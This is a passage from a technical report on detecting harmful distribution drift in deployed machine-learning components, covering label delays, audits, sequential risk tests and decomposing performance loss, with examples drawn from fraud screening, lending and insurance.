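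Changes in the inputs can cancel out in the average prediction. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer attributes that shift together, one towards lower predicted default and the other towards higher. The average prediction stays the same, so an analyst who looks only at the average will conclude that the population is stable. This does no harm if both shifts are real and the model handles them correctly, but if one is a data fault, many individual predictions are wrong.

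At the bank, a steady number of alerts can likewise hide a serious loss. Suppose fraud rises from 0.5 to 0.67 percent of payments while the component's detection rate falls from 80 to 60 percent. The extra alerts from more fraud offset those lost to weaker detection, so the monthly total stays at about 13,950. The bank now misses about 2,700 frauds instead of 1,000, and its loss rises from $499,500 to about $1.17 million. The full distribution of the scores might still reveal the change, so the bank should test it as well as the total number of alerts.

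### The order of steps

A component can also become riskier because the work around it is done in a different order. Most business software keeps an event log, which records each step with a case number and a time. Process mining is the analysis of such logs. Take an insurer whose staff verify the documents for each claim before an AI component scores it. After a software update, some claims go to the component first. The insurer handles 1,000 claims a week and counts how often one step directly follows another:

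| Step and next step | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Register → verify | 1,000 | 400 |
| Register → score | 0 | 600 |
| Verify → score | 1,000 | 400 |
| Score → verify | 0 | 600 |
| Score → decide | 1,000 | 400 |
| Verify → decide | 0 | 600 |

Each step still happens once per claim, so a count of completed steps looks normal. But for 600 claims a week, the component now scores the amount the customer entered instead of the amount staff verified. The field has the same name and format as before, so the file passes its validity checks. If staff correct only a few claims, the distribution of amounts barely changes either. The insurer can detect the change by tracking the share of claims in which verification comes before scoring. That share falls from 100 to 40 percent, far more than chance could explain. ADWIN can monitor it too, with a 1 for each claim verified before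 scoring and a 0 for every other claim.

Few insurers would think of the right rule in advance. Yeshchenko, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Drift Detection for Event Sequence Data of Business Processes*, automated the search. Their system derives many such rules from the log and calculates how often each holds in successive periods. It then groups rules whose rates rise and fall together and looks for the dates when each group changed. Grouping helps because one change breaks many rules at once, as the table's six rows illustrate.

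The system achieved an average F-score of 0.96 on artificial logs into which researchers had built known changes. A score of 1 would mean that it found every change and raised no false alarms. Real changes are often messier than those in the artificial logs. Yeshchenko and colleagues sketch how a new guideline at a hospital could merge two triage steps for sepsis patients into one, and the second step would then disappear from the log.

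Some changes to a process don't affect the order of its steps. *Incremental Predictive Process Monitoring* (Di Francescomarino, Ghidini and colleagues, 2018) describes an insurer that gives some claims a basic check and others a complex one. At first the insurer chooses the check by the value of the claim. Later it chooses by the claimant's age, and everyone aged 50 or over gets the complex check. If the share of complex checks stays the same, the log contains the same sequences in the same proportions, although different people now go through them. To notice this, the insurer has to combine the log with data about the claims, for example by tracking the average value of those that get the complex check. To save money, the insurer makes a second change and stops contacting hospitals. This change is easy to detect because the step disappears from the log.

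### What tests without labels cannot detect

In the last row of the lender's table, every band defaulted more often but the index stayed at zero. A better test on the inputs would not have helped. An alarm rule without labels uses only the inputs and whatever the component computes from them. If P(X) stays the same and only P(Y|X) changes, these data have exactly the same distribution after the change as before. The alarm then goes off exactly as often as it did when nothing was wrong. More generally, for any such rule,

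probability of an alarm after the change − probability of an alarm before ≤ δ

where δ measures how far the distribution of a whole batch of inputs has moved. (Formally, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event.) If δ is zero, the rule does no better than chance, however clever it is and however much data it gets.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves that estimates of how likely a model is to be wrong on each case, when made from the inputs, cannot detect a change in the correct outputs if the inputs stay the same. In one test, Sanderink pooled such estimates over batches of 10,000 photographs. When the photographs were degraded, the pooled estimate separated bad batches from good ones with an AUC of 0.955. When only the correct labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.500, no better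 than chance.

Sanderink also tried the method on a model that ranks up to 100 American shares, and the method identified the model's bad days with an AUC of about 0.55. This is weaker evidence, because it comes from a historical simulation on one group of shares, and the ranking model itself missed its performance target in the final test period. The theorem doesn't depend on either experiment.

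The theorem covers only pure concept drift, a special case in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes it from mixed drift, in which both change, and only mixed drift is detectable without labels. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors of concept drift rely on the assumption that P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. Papers often call concept drift "real" and input drift "virtual", according to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023). The term "virtual" is unfortunate because input drift can cause financial losses.

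Concept drift sometimes shows up in the inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that looks up everybody's credit record for marketing purposes. A scorecard that treats several recent enquiries as a warning sign now rates the whole population as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. This is concept drift, because an enquiry indicates less risk than it used to, but the number of enquiries has also jumped, so a test on the inputs will raise an alarm. In another of their examples, such a test would miss the drift at first. Higher inflation or interest rates reduce people's ability to pay their debts, while the attributes in a debt-collection scorecard stay stable for some time.

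A business can reduce this blind spot by recording more data, as a lender does when it adds postponed payments. It can never eliminate the blind spot, because it would have to record every cause of the outcome. Only tests that use outcomes can detect the remaining concept drift.

### Watching the boundary conditions

Tests on data also can't detect a change in the cost of an error. In Scenario C, the only sign of such a change was in the bank's ledger. A model's data also doesn't cover the sales staff who act on its predictions. Du Pisanie and colleagues mention a marketing scorecard whose population and outcomes are stable, but where the person making the calls affects the result.

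Most boundary conditions therefore need their own source. Payment volume and completed reviews change daily, and the bank can monitor them with ADWIN or a simple threshold. Recovery rates take longer to settle, so finance might update the cost per missed fraud once a month. New rules, contracts and software versions take effect on known dates, so a shared calendar tracks them better than any statistical test. The calendar is especially useful for explaining alarms. If the distribution of payment amounts jumps on the day the bank raises its transfer limit, the analyst can find a likely cause within minutes.

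Few published monitoring systems extend to the business process itself. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) reviews 94 sources and sorts what they monitor into five layers, from data preparation to the business application that uses the results. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. Most concentrated on the model and its immediate inputs and outputs.

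### Too many alarms

A bank that sets up all these tests will soon have more alarms than it can investigate. If it tests 40 inputs every day at the 5 percent level, it should expect two false alarms a day even when nothing changes. If the inputs are independent, it will have at least one false alarm on 87 percent of days. The standard correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so the bank tests each input at the 0.125 percent level and expects one false alarm every 20 days.

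This correction reduces false alarms caused by chance but filters out few real changes that are too small to matter. With 100,000 cases in each sample, it raises the gap needed for a significant Kolmogorov-Smirnov result from 0.6 to only about 0.9 percentage points. The bank also needs to set a minimum size for each change and ignore anything smaller, even if it is statistically significant. For input drift, the bank could estimate that size by reweighting past data to shift one input at a time and recalculating the loss. An input that can move by ten points without adding $10,000 a month to the loss doesn't need a tight limit.

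Regular weekly and seasonal patterns also cause many alarms. Payments differ between Mondays and Saturdays, and between November and December, and ADWIN may shorten its window every weekend. The usual remedy is to compare each Monday with earlier Mondays and each December with the previous one, but this can suppress an important alarm. A monitor that compared one December with another might have treated the beverage maker's holiday labels as normal, although the component had apparently never learned to read them. It is safer to compare current cases both with the same season last year, to see whether they are unusual for the business, and with the training data, to see whether they are unusual for the model.

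Small groups have the opposite problem, since a change that affects all their members can go unnoticed in the total. If a group makes up 2 percent of a lender's applicants and all of them move from a band holding 30 percent of applicants to one holding 20 percent, the stability index is only about 0.003. Testing the group separately helps only if it is large enough. With 100 cases in each sample, a gap has to reach 19 percentage points to be significant on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The lender can pool several months of data for such groups, but it will then detect changes later. Naveed and colleagues found that few of the monitoring methods they reviewed checked for problems in subgroups.

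Staff who get too many useless alarms stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Fifteen of the 94 sources in the review report trouble with badly set thresholds or poor alarms. Combining the alarms that a single failure triggers is still an unsolved problem. If a broken join empties eight columns, the bank will get eight input alarms and probably an output alarm. Setting up the checks in order helps, because the bank can hold back later alarms for data that have already failed a validity check. The bank should also record what staff did about each alarm. If nobody has acted on any of the last 50 alarms from a test, its limit is probably too strict.

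### How well the tools have been tested

For a company that prefers to buy a monitoring system, a November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists 60 tools, most of them open-source software or commercial online services. The review covers 94 sources, including 37 academic sources and 39 tool websites. Of the 94, 78 present an approach or a tool. Among these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

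Of the 45, 42 come from outside the academic literature, mostly from vendors' websites, which exist to sell a product. Eight of the 24 academic sources reported a live evaluation, compared with one of the 54 others. That total of nine is lower than one might have expected, because the review included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that came with evidence of real deployment. The evaluations mostly measured technical qualities, such as accuracy and speed, and few looked at whether monitoring had reduced a company's losses.

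Only two of the 94 sources monitor concept drift directly, while input drift and prediction drift are among the most common targets. Many other sources track predictive performance, which would also fall after a harmful concept drift, so they could detect it indirectly. A buyer should still ask what a "drift detection" feature compares, because one that compares only inputs and predictions can't detect the change in the last row of the lender's table.

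A buyer can also test the tool on its own historical data. The bank could take last year's payments, leave some months unchanged and alter others, for example by doubling the fraud, emptying a column or converting some amounts to cents. The number of alarms in the unchanged months shows how much work the tool will create. The altered months show which changes the tool detects and how many days it takes. In Scenario A, the unreviewed alerts alone cost the bank about $500,000 a month, so each day's delay in adding reviewers costs about $17,000.

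## Measuring harm when outcomes arrive late or never

The fraud-screening bank can detect a change by testing inputs and scores, but these tests don't measure the harm the change causes. To measure it, the bank has to compare its component's decisions with which payments were actually fraudulent. It often learns this late, and for some payments it never does.

### Late outcomes

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, and payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model. In Scenario B, where the component flags only 60 percent of fraud, a four-month wait would cost a bank an extra $1.6 million.

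If the bank judges the component sooner, it overestimates the share of fraud the component catches, because staff confirm caught fraud almost at once while missed fraud comes to light slowly. At the baseline, the component catches 4,000 frauds a month and misses 1,000, a rate of 80 percent. If customers have reported only 30 percent of the missed frauds so far, the bank knows of 4,300 frauds and calculates that the component caught 93 percent of them. In Scenario B, the same early count gives 3,000 out of 3,600, or 83 percent, which is still above the 80 percent in the register, so the bank would not notice a problem.

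Early estimates of a loan default rate can be too low or too high. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans in January, and 600 of them, or 6 percent, will default within three years. By July, 120 have defaulted and 280 have been repaid early. If the lender counts all the other loans as good, it gets a default rate of 1.2 percent. If it counts only the 400 loans that have defaulted or been repaid, it gets 30 percent.

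A lender can more safely compare loans of the same age, as the CFPB did with credit cards. If 180 of 10,000 loans made in January default within six months, compared with 120 a year earlier, the lender has an early warning. It can't yet tell whether more borrowers will default overall or the same number will default sooner.

### Outcomes for only some cases

A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data contain outcomes only for the cases that earlier decisions selected. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists more examples from hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

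*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that testing a credit model only on accepted applicants overstates its performance, because an earlier model rated those applicants as the least risky. If the lender based its decisions only on the recorded inputs, accepted and refused applicants with the same inputs should default equally often. The lender can then correct the overstatement by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. This doesn't help with kinds of applicant it has never accepted.

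Weighting also fails if staff used information that the model doesn't have. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same score, and staff turn down 200 of them because of a court judgment that isn't among the inputs. The 800 accepted applicants default at a rate of 5 percent, and the other 200 would have defaulted at 20 percent. The lender then records a default rate of 5 percent for this score, but the rate for all 1,000 applicants would have been 8 percent. If the lender later automates the decision and drops the manual check, defaults will rise even though neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

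A more reliable remedy is to approve a few applicants at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample from a real lender, which let them check their corrections against the whole range of applicants. Guessing the missing outcomes to train a better model brought only modest gains. Correcting the evaluation was more useful, and using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8 percent. Random approvals cost money. If a lender approves 300 loans of $1,000 that it would normally refuse, a quarter of them default, and it loses 60 percent of each defaulted loan, the sample costs $45,000 before interest.

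### Outcomes that the decision changes

A mobile operator might offer a discount to 1,000 customers who its model predicts will leave. If 600 of them would have left and the discount persuades half of those to stay, only 300 leave. The operator then calculates that 30 percent of the predictions were correct, when the true figure is 60 percent, and a more effective discount would make this error larger.

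In lending, the distortion can go the other way. The bank that charged risky borrowers more interest caused some of the defaults it had predicted, which made its model look more accurate. In the discount example, waiting longer wouldn't help, because the operator can never observe whether a customer who received the discount would have left without it. The operator can measure the discount's effect by withholding it from 100 randomly chosen flagged customers. About 60 of them should leave if the model still works.

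### Risk monitoring as a test

Once a company has some trustworthy labels, it needs a rule for when they justify an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a rule that ignores harmless drift. They test only for a harmful shift, meaning drift that raises the risk by more than a tolerance set in advance. "Risk" here is the expected loss per case, for example the error rate, and not the total over a month. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the risks of successive cases, the running risk after t cases is

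(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) ÷ t

The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the reference risk plus the tolerance. The alternative is that it does so at some point. The company also chooses a probability δ, such as 5 percent, and the method guarantees that

probability of ever raising an alarm, if the null hypothesis is true ≤ δ

Neither risk can be observed directly, so the method uses a cautious estimate of each. It calculates an upper bound on the reference risk from the labelled test cases, and a lower bound on the running risk from the labels that have arrived since launch. It raises an alarm when

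lower bound on running risk > upper bound on reference risk + tolerance

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound fails with a probability of at most 2.5 percent, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. The labels can arrive late and in batches.

Suppose a company tested its component on 2,000 reference cases and found errors in 5 percent of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a margin of

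√(ln(1 ÷ 0.025) ÷ (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 3.0 percentage points

The upper bound on the reference error rate is therefore about 8 percent. With a tolerance of 2 points, the company raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the current error rate passes 10 percent. The next table shows roughly how many labelled cases the company needs to reach that point if it uses the same formula for the lower bound and looks at the data only once.

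| Current error rate | Harmful by the company's definition? | Labelled cases before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | No | No alarm expected |
| 9% | Yes | No alarm expected |
| 12% | Yes | About 4,800 |
| 15% | Yes | About 750 |
| 20% | Yes | About 190 |

The company wanted to know about any error rate above 7 percent, but it would probably never detect a rate of 9 percent, however many labels it collected after launch, because its reference sample was small. With 20,000 reference cases, the upper bound would be about 6 percent. For simple right-or-wrong errors, the exact binomial calculation is tighter and gives an upper bound of about 6 percent even with 2,000 cases.

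### Looking more than once

An ordinary bound is valid for a single look at a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. A company that checks its component every week risks a false alarm each time. If it runs a two-sided test at the 5 percent level on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. That chance approaches 100 percent if the company keeps testing indefinitely.

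One solution is to split the 5 percent between the looks. The company could allow a failure probability of 3 percent at the first look, 0.76 percent at the second and 0.03 percent at the tenth, following a formula whose terms never add up to more than 5 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that newer bounds, designed to hold at all times, were tighter than this method at every sample size they tried.

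Many of these newer bounds work like a bet. A gambler bets against the claim that the component's error rate is at most 10 percent. Each correct output multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9, and each error multiplies it by 1.9. If the error rate is exactly 10 percent, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches 40 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, no matter how often anyone checks. The company can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the money reaches that level.

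*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses bets of this form. If the component errs in 20 percent of cases, the gambler's money grows by about 4.5 percent per case and typically reaches the limit after about 85 cases. This is fewer than half of the 190 cases in the table, even though the company may now check the results after every case. Smaller increases in the error rate call for smaller bets, which take longer to reach the limit.

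Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images they had blurred, shifted slightly or scribbled on. Only the shifted images consistently triggered the alarm, though to a person the shift looks like the least serious change. A test on the inputs might have ranked these changes differently.

### Monitoring without labels

Some companies estimate performance from the model's own confidence. If the model gives each of 1,000 released payments a 0.1 percent chance of being fraudulent, the bank expects to have missed one fraud. Solozobov points out that this works only while the stated probabilities are accurate, and concept drift makes them less accurate. In tests with artificial drift on about 590,000 transactions, a set of indicators that don't need labels detected every case of input drift and none of the pure concept drift.

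*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas by training a second model to estimate how wrong the first one is on each case. These estimates tend to be poor, and in the paper's experiments they explained less than 30 percent of the variation in the true errors. The adapted method therefore uses them only to separate cases with probably large errors from the rest. It sets the dividing line on labelled reference data, so that at most a fifth of the cases it flags as having large errors are flagged wrongly. After launch, it monitors the size of the flagged group.

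The guarantee against false alarms now depends on the assumption that the share of all cases the second model wrongly puts in the large-error group does not rise after launch. At the bank, a new kind of payment that looks odd but is harmless could break this assumption. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments, but where it failed, the share usually rose by less than one percentage point.

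A more serious problem is missed harm. The team trained models on US census data from 2014 to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then used each model in other states and later years. Their method detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, and only about 2 percent of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 1 percent. The team counted any rise in the error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. An alarm from this method is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

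### Correcting machine-made labels

A few true labels can remove the need for that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label a large number of cases and use a small number of true labels to measure how far its labels are off. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate by machine labels on the many cases + (true error rate − error rate by machine labels) on the few cases

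Suppose an insurer uses a component to sort claims. A language model re-sorts 10,000 recent claims and flags 8 percent as sorted wrongly by the component. Staff check another 200 claims, chosen at random, and find 24 errors, or 12 percent. The language model had flagged only 18 of those 200, or 9 percent. It evidently misses some errors, so the insurer adds the 3-point difference to the original 8 percent and estimates an error rate of 11 percent.

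The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the language model is. A good language model makes the estimate more precise. If staff and the language model disagreed about 8 of the 200 claims, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the staff's checks alone. The insurer would have needed about 520 checks to get the same precision without machine labels. Zhang and colleagues also multiply the machine-labelled parts of the formula by a factor they set from earlier data. If the machine labels are useless, the factor falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the true labels.

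They then feed these estimates into the same alarm rule. In their main experiments, each time step brought one case with a true label and 15 without. In the first experiment, they monitored an image classifier while the pictures gradually became noisier. The running risk passed the tolerance at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, the version that used only true labels raised one at about step 800, and a method that used no true labels never did. When they used the classifier's own outputs as machine labels and a different loss function, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

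The second experiment monitored a small language model that answered questions from several benchmarks. The questions became harder from step 200. The running risk passed the tolerance at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used only true labels. Stronger labelling models led to earlier alarms. The alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a much smaller model.

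Machine labels shortened the delay modestly, from 200 steps to 160 in the first experiment and from 250 to 220 in the second. By default, the team accepted a total false-alarm probability of 25 percent, and a company that insisted on 5 percent would wait longer.

The true labels must also come from a random sample of current cases. An insurer can get such labels because a trained person can classify a claim correctly today, but a lender can't yet know whether last week's borrower will default, and a language model's guess is no substitute for that outcome.

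### How many payments to audit

The fraud-screening bank could get labels sooner by investigating a random sample of the payments it released. At the baseline, about 0.1 percent of payments that the component didn't flag are fraudulent. In Scenario B, the share rises to about 0.2 percent, which costs the bank an extra $400,000 a month.

An audit of 1,000 payments finds an average of one fraud at the baseline and two in Scenario B, a difference too small for one audit to detect reliably. It finds two or more frauds about a quarter of the time at the baseline, and one or none about 40 percent of the time in Scenario B.

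The bank needs to audit roughly 8,000 to 10,000 payments to tell the two rates apart. With 10,000, it expects 10 frauds at the baseline and 20 in Scenario B. If it raises an alarm at 16 or more frauds, it has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 84 percent chance of detecting the change. With 8,000 payments and an alarm at 14, those chances are 3 and 73 percent. This assumes that the bank knows the baseline rate exactly. If that rate comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs to cover about 19,000 payments.

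The bank's staff can do 15,000 reviews a month and already use 13,950 of them on alerts. If they audited 1,000 payments a month, they would need eight to ten months to find out whether Scenario B was happening, and it would cost the bank $3.2 million to $4 million during that time. Customers' complaints would probably reveal the problem sooner. Such audits are more useful for components that make frequent errors, or for fraud that customers rarely notice. Reviewers also have to be able to recognise fraud, which may mean calling the customer.

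### Targeted audits

The bank can save effort by auditing more heavily where it expects to find fraud. Suppose 50,000 of the roughly 986,000 released payments scored just below the flagging threshold, and these payments include 900 of the 1,000 missed frauds. If the bank audits 1,000 payments from this group and 1,500 from the other 936,000, it should find about 18 frauds in the first group and usually none in the second.

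The raw result, 18 frauds in 2,500 payments, gives a rate of 0.7 percent, which is seven times too high. To correct it, the bank has to weight each audited payment by the number of payments it represents, which is 50 in the first group and 624 in the second. The 18 frauds, all in the first group, therefore represent 900, and any fraud in the second group would add 624. The resulting total is correct on average and about as precise as one from a purely random audit of 9,000 payments.

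The saving depends on fraud staying in the group where the bank expects it. If criminals learn to make their payments look ordinary, the extra 1,000 missed frauds in Scenario B may all fall in the second group. The audit would then find fewer than two frauds there on average, and about one time in six it would find none. The weights keep the estimate correct on average, but each fraud found there would add 624 to it. A bank that audited only suspicious payments would never find these frauds, and no weighting could correct its estimate.

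Several newer methods address this trade-off. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) sets the size of an audit by the evidence of drift, but draws cases at random within the current period or within each group, because its bound on the risk depends on random sampling. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) samples records with unequal probabilities while keeping bounds that hold at all times, and it typically needed far fewer checks than competing methods. However, it studied a fixed set of records, not a changing stream of payments. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) caps the weights so that one unlikely case can't dominate the estimate. The cap reduces noise, but the estimate is no longer exactly right on average.

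Besides choosing which cases to check, a company can choose when to check them. With a budget of one label per 100 cases, a change that happens just after a check goes undetected for the next 99 cases. Cao proved that no schedule based only on past labels can avoid a delay of this kind. A company can shorten the delay by labelling a burst of cases when the inputs shift, and raising an alarm only if the labels confirm the harm.

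The labels are essential because similar shifts in inputs can have opposite effects on a model's error. In Cao's data, a model trained to predict income in California had comparable changes in its inputs when applied to Washington, DC and South Dakota. Its error fell from 17.1 to 14.9 percent in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8 percent in South Dakota.

With a budget of 0.2 percent, the method triggered by inputs detected harmful shifts in the income data at least 12 times as fast as schedules based only on past labels. But the harmless shift in Washington caused it to request nearly every label. On a second task, where errors rose but the inputs stayed the same, it missed the change in all 500 simulated runs. A version that also checked some cases regularly missed it in 49 runs. These experiments assume that labels arrive as soon as they are requested.

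### Running averages and large losses

The false-alarm guarantee limits how often a company will investigate for nothing, but a justified alarm can still come very late because the running risk averages over all past results. The delay grows with the time the component worked well before failing. Suppose a component works for a year with an error rate of 5 percent, which then jumps to 15 percent. After three more months, the running average is only 7 percent. It takes another nine months to reach the 10 percent limit from the earlier example, and no alarm is possible until then, even though 15 percent of current outputs are wrong.

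Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the company starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. A test that starts on the day of the change isn't diluted by the good months before it. However, the guarantee is weaker. The chance of ever having a false alarm is no longer limited to 5 percent, but the average time until one is at least 20 checks, or 20 months if the company checks once a month. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* takes a simpler approach and reduces the weight of older labels by 5 percent with each new batch.

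*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applied restarted monitors to models that predicted which American mortgage borrowers would pay off their loans early, using the Freddie Mac data set. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, but a model may still rank them correctly. Xu therefore monitored the number of early repayments separately from the link between a loan's score and its repayment. Monitoring of a model that had not been updated since 2015 began in January 2016. The monitor for the number of repayments first raised an alarm in January 2018, and the restarted monitor for the link detected a weakening in April 2018. A lender learns of early repayments within the month, so waiting for outcomes hardly delayed either detection.

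The guarantees also require a loss with a known maximum, and Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that financial losses may not have one. Even a known maximum can be too large to be useful. Missed fraud costs the fraud-screening bank about 40 cents per payment on average, but a single missed business transfer could cost it $200,000. With 2,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 3 percent of the maximum, or about $6,000 per payment. Bounds that adapt to the spread of the losses are narrower, but they can't rule out a rare large loss that hasn't appeared in the sample. The bank would do better to apply the test to the share of fraud it misses, multiply the result by the current cost of a missed fraud, and investigate every very large transfer individually.

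## Finding the cause and choosing a response

Once the fraud-screening bank has evidence that its losses have risen, it has to find the cause before it makes any lasting change. Retraining the model, which many companies do by reflex, does not fix a shortage of reviewers and can make a data fault worse. The bank should check for data faults first, then check the boundary conditions, and only then ask how much of the increase came from a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, and how much from a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes.

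This can take days, so the bank may need to limit the damage first. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* describes a controller that does this automatically. It calculates an upper bound on the current error rate from a random sample of recent labels. While the bound stays below a set limit, the controller makes only corrections that need few resources. If the bound exceeds the limit, the controller hands cases to people and moves on to rollback or retraining, with a minimum wait between such steps. It also estimates the kind of drift, but it learned to recognise the kinds from artificial examples, so someone still has to check the cause.

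### Data faults and boundary conditions first

Analysts should check for data faults first, because the check is quick and the faults can look like concept drift. In Leest and colleagues' music streaming example, a failed join between two tables records zero activity for some daily listeners. These listeners rarely cancel, so the cancellation rate among users with zero recorded activity falls. An analyst who sees only the recorded data will conclude that the relation between activity and cancellation has changed. To avoid this mistake, the analyst should look for failed validity checks, recent software releases and out-of-date tables, and compare a few dozen recorded cases with their original sources.

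To check the boundary conditions, the analyst puts their current values from the register into the loss formula. If the component still flags 80 percent of fraud and 1 percent of legitimate payments but the loss has nearly tripled, as in Scenario A, the cause is outside the model. The analyst has to do this check before analyzing the model's errors, because that analysis would find nothing in Scenario C.

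Wang proposes a similar order for credit scorecards that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad. The analyst tests whether a change in the composition of the portfolio explains the decline, then whether input drift does, and attributes only the rest to the model. The drawback is that the analyst also attributes to the model anything the earlier steps miss, including the effect of an undetected data fault.

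### Splitting the change in performance

If the data are sound and the boundary conditions haven't changed, the analyst can use DISDE, which Liu and colleagues applied to census data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced the technique. It needs labelled cases from before and after the change.

Suppose an insurer's component sorts claims, and its error rate has risen from 6.0 to 12.2 percent since the insurer began selling travel policies. (These numbers are invented.)

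| Kind of claim | Share before | Share now | Shared mix | Error rate before | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60% | 30% | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| Home | 40% | 40% | 50% | 9% | 11% |
| Travel | 0% | 30% | 0% | none | 20% |

DISDE's weights, p × q ÷ (p + q), produce the shared mix from the old share p and the new share q of each kind of claim. For car claims the weight is 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, and for home claims 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2, so each makes up half of the shared mix. The insurer then calculates four averages:

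- old error rates with the old mix: 6.0 percent
- old error rates with the shared mix: 6.5 percent
- new error rates with the shared mix: 8.5 percent
- new error rates with the new mix: 12.2 percent

The first step, 0.5 points, comes from giving more weight to home claims, which were always harder. The second step, 2.0 points, compares the same mix of claims before and after, so it measures the change in P(Y|X). The last step, 3.7 points, comes mostly from travel claims, which were new to the component. The change in P(X) therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 6.2 points.

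Real cases have too many inputs for such a table, so DISDE estimates the shared mix with a second model:

1. Calculate the average loss on the old cases and on the new ones.
2. Train a second model to tell from the inputs alone whether a case is old or new.
3. Weight each old case by its estimated probability of being new, and each new case by its estimated probability of being old. (If the two samples differ in size, the weights need a correction.)
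4. Calculate the average loss on each set again with these weights, which gives the two middle figures.
5. Subtract each of the four figures from the next.

A case gets a large weight if it could have come from either period and almost none if it clearly belongs to one.

DISDE assumes that old and new inputs overlap. Travel claims have no counterpart in the old data, so nobody can tell whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for them, and DISDE attributes their errors to a change in P(X) by default. If only a few cases overlap, the figure for P(Y|X) describes those cases and may not apply to the rest.

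Cai and colleagues link each part of the loss in performance to a remedy. If familiar but difficult cases have become more common, the model's builders can retrain on the old data with more weight on those cases. If new kinds of case are responsible, the builders have to collect examples of them. If the loss comes from a change in P(Y|X), they need new labels or a missing input.

The researchers tested DISDE on models that predict from census records whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was right for 70 percent of people there but only 61 percent in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the loss to P(Y|X). The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent without any training data from that state. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting raised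 accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 percent. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the loss came mainly from unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. The researchers knew the causes because they had created them, but an analyst who finds that P(Y|X) accounts for much of a loss still has to guess which input is missing.

The split can also explain why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues used it to examine a training method that makes a network represent old and new satellite images similarly. The method reduced the part of the loss due to P(X), but the part due to P(Y|X) grew, and the model performed no better than one trained in the ordinary way.

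Average performance across all cases may hide a group for which the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether there is such a group and then searches for the variables that explain the decline in performance. A person who knows the process has to confirm that these variables are the cause.

### What a repair would gain

DISDE needs recent labels, and a company with a broken data feed may not have any. Leest and colleagues (October 2026) estimate the damage by reproducing the fault in old cases whose outcomes are known. If the customer's age is now missing in 60 percent of records, they delete it from old records until the same share is missing. They also weight the old records so that the inputs the fault did not affect match today's mix of customers. Then they run the model and count its errors. To estimate how much repairing one fault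 would help, they repeat the test with only that fault removed.

Their method covers changes in the population and in the recording of data together, because assuming the wrong kind of change gives bad estimates. They tested this on a model that predicts cancellations, using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cancellations found. When users really became less active, reweighting old cases to match the new inputs estimated the score to within 0.01 on average. When a data join failed for half the users, the same reweighting was off by 0.16, while assuming no change would have been off by 0.09.

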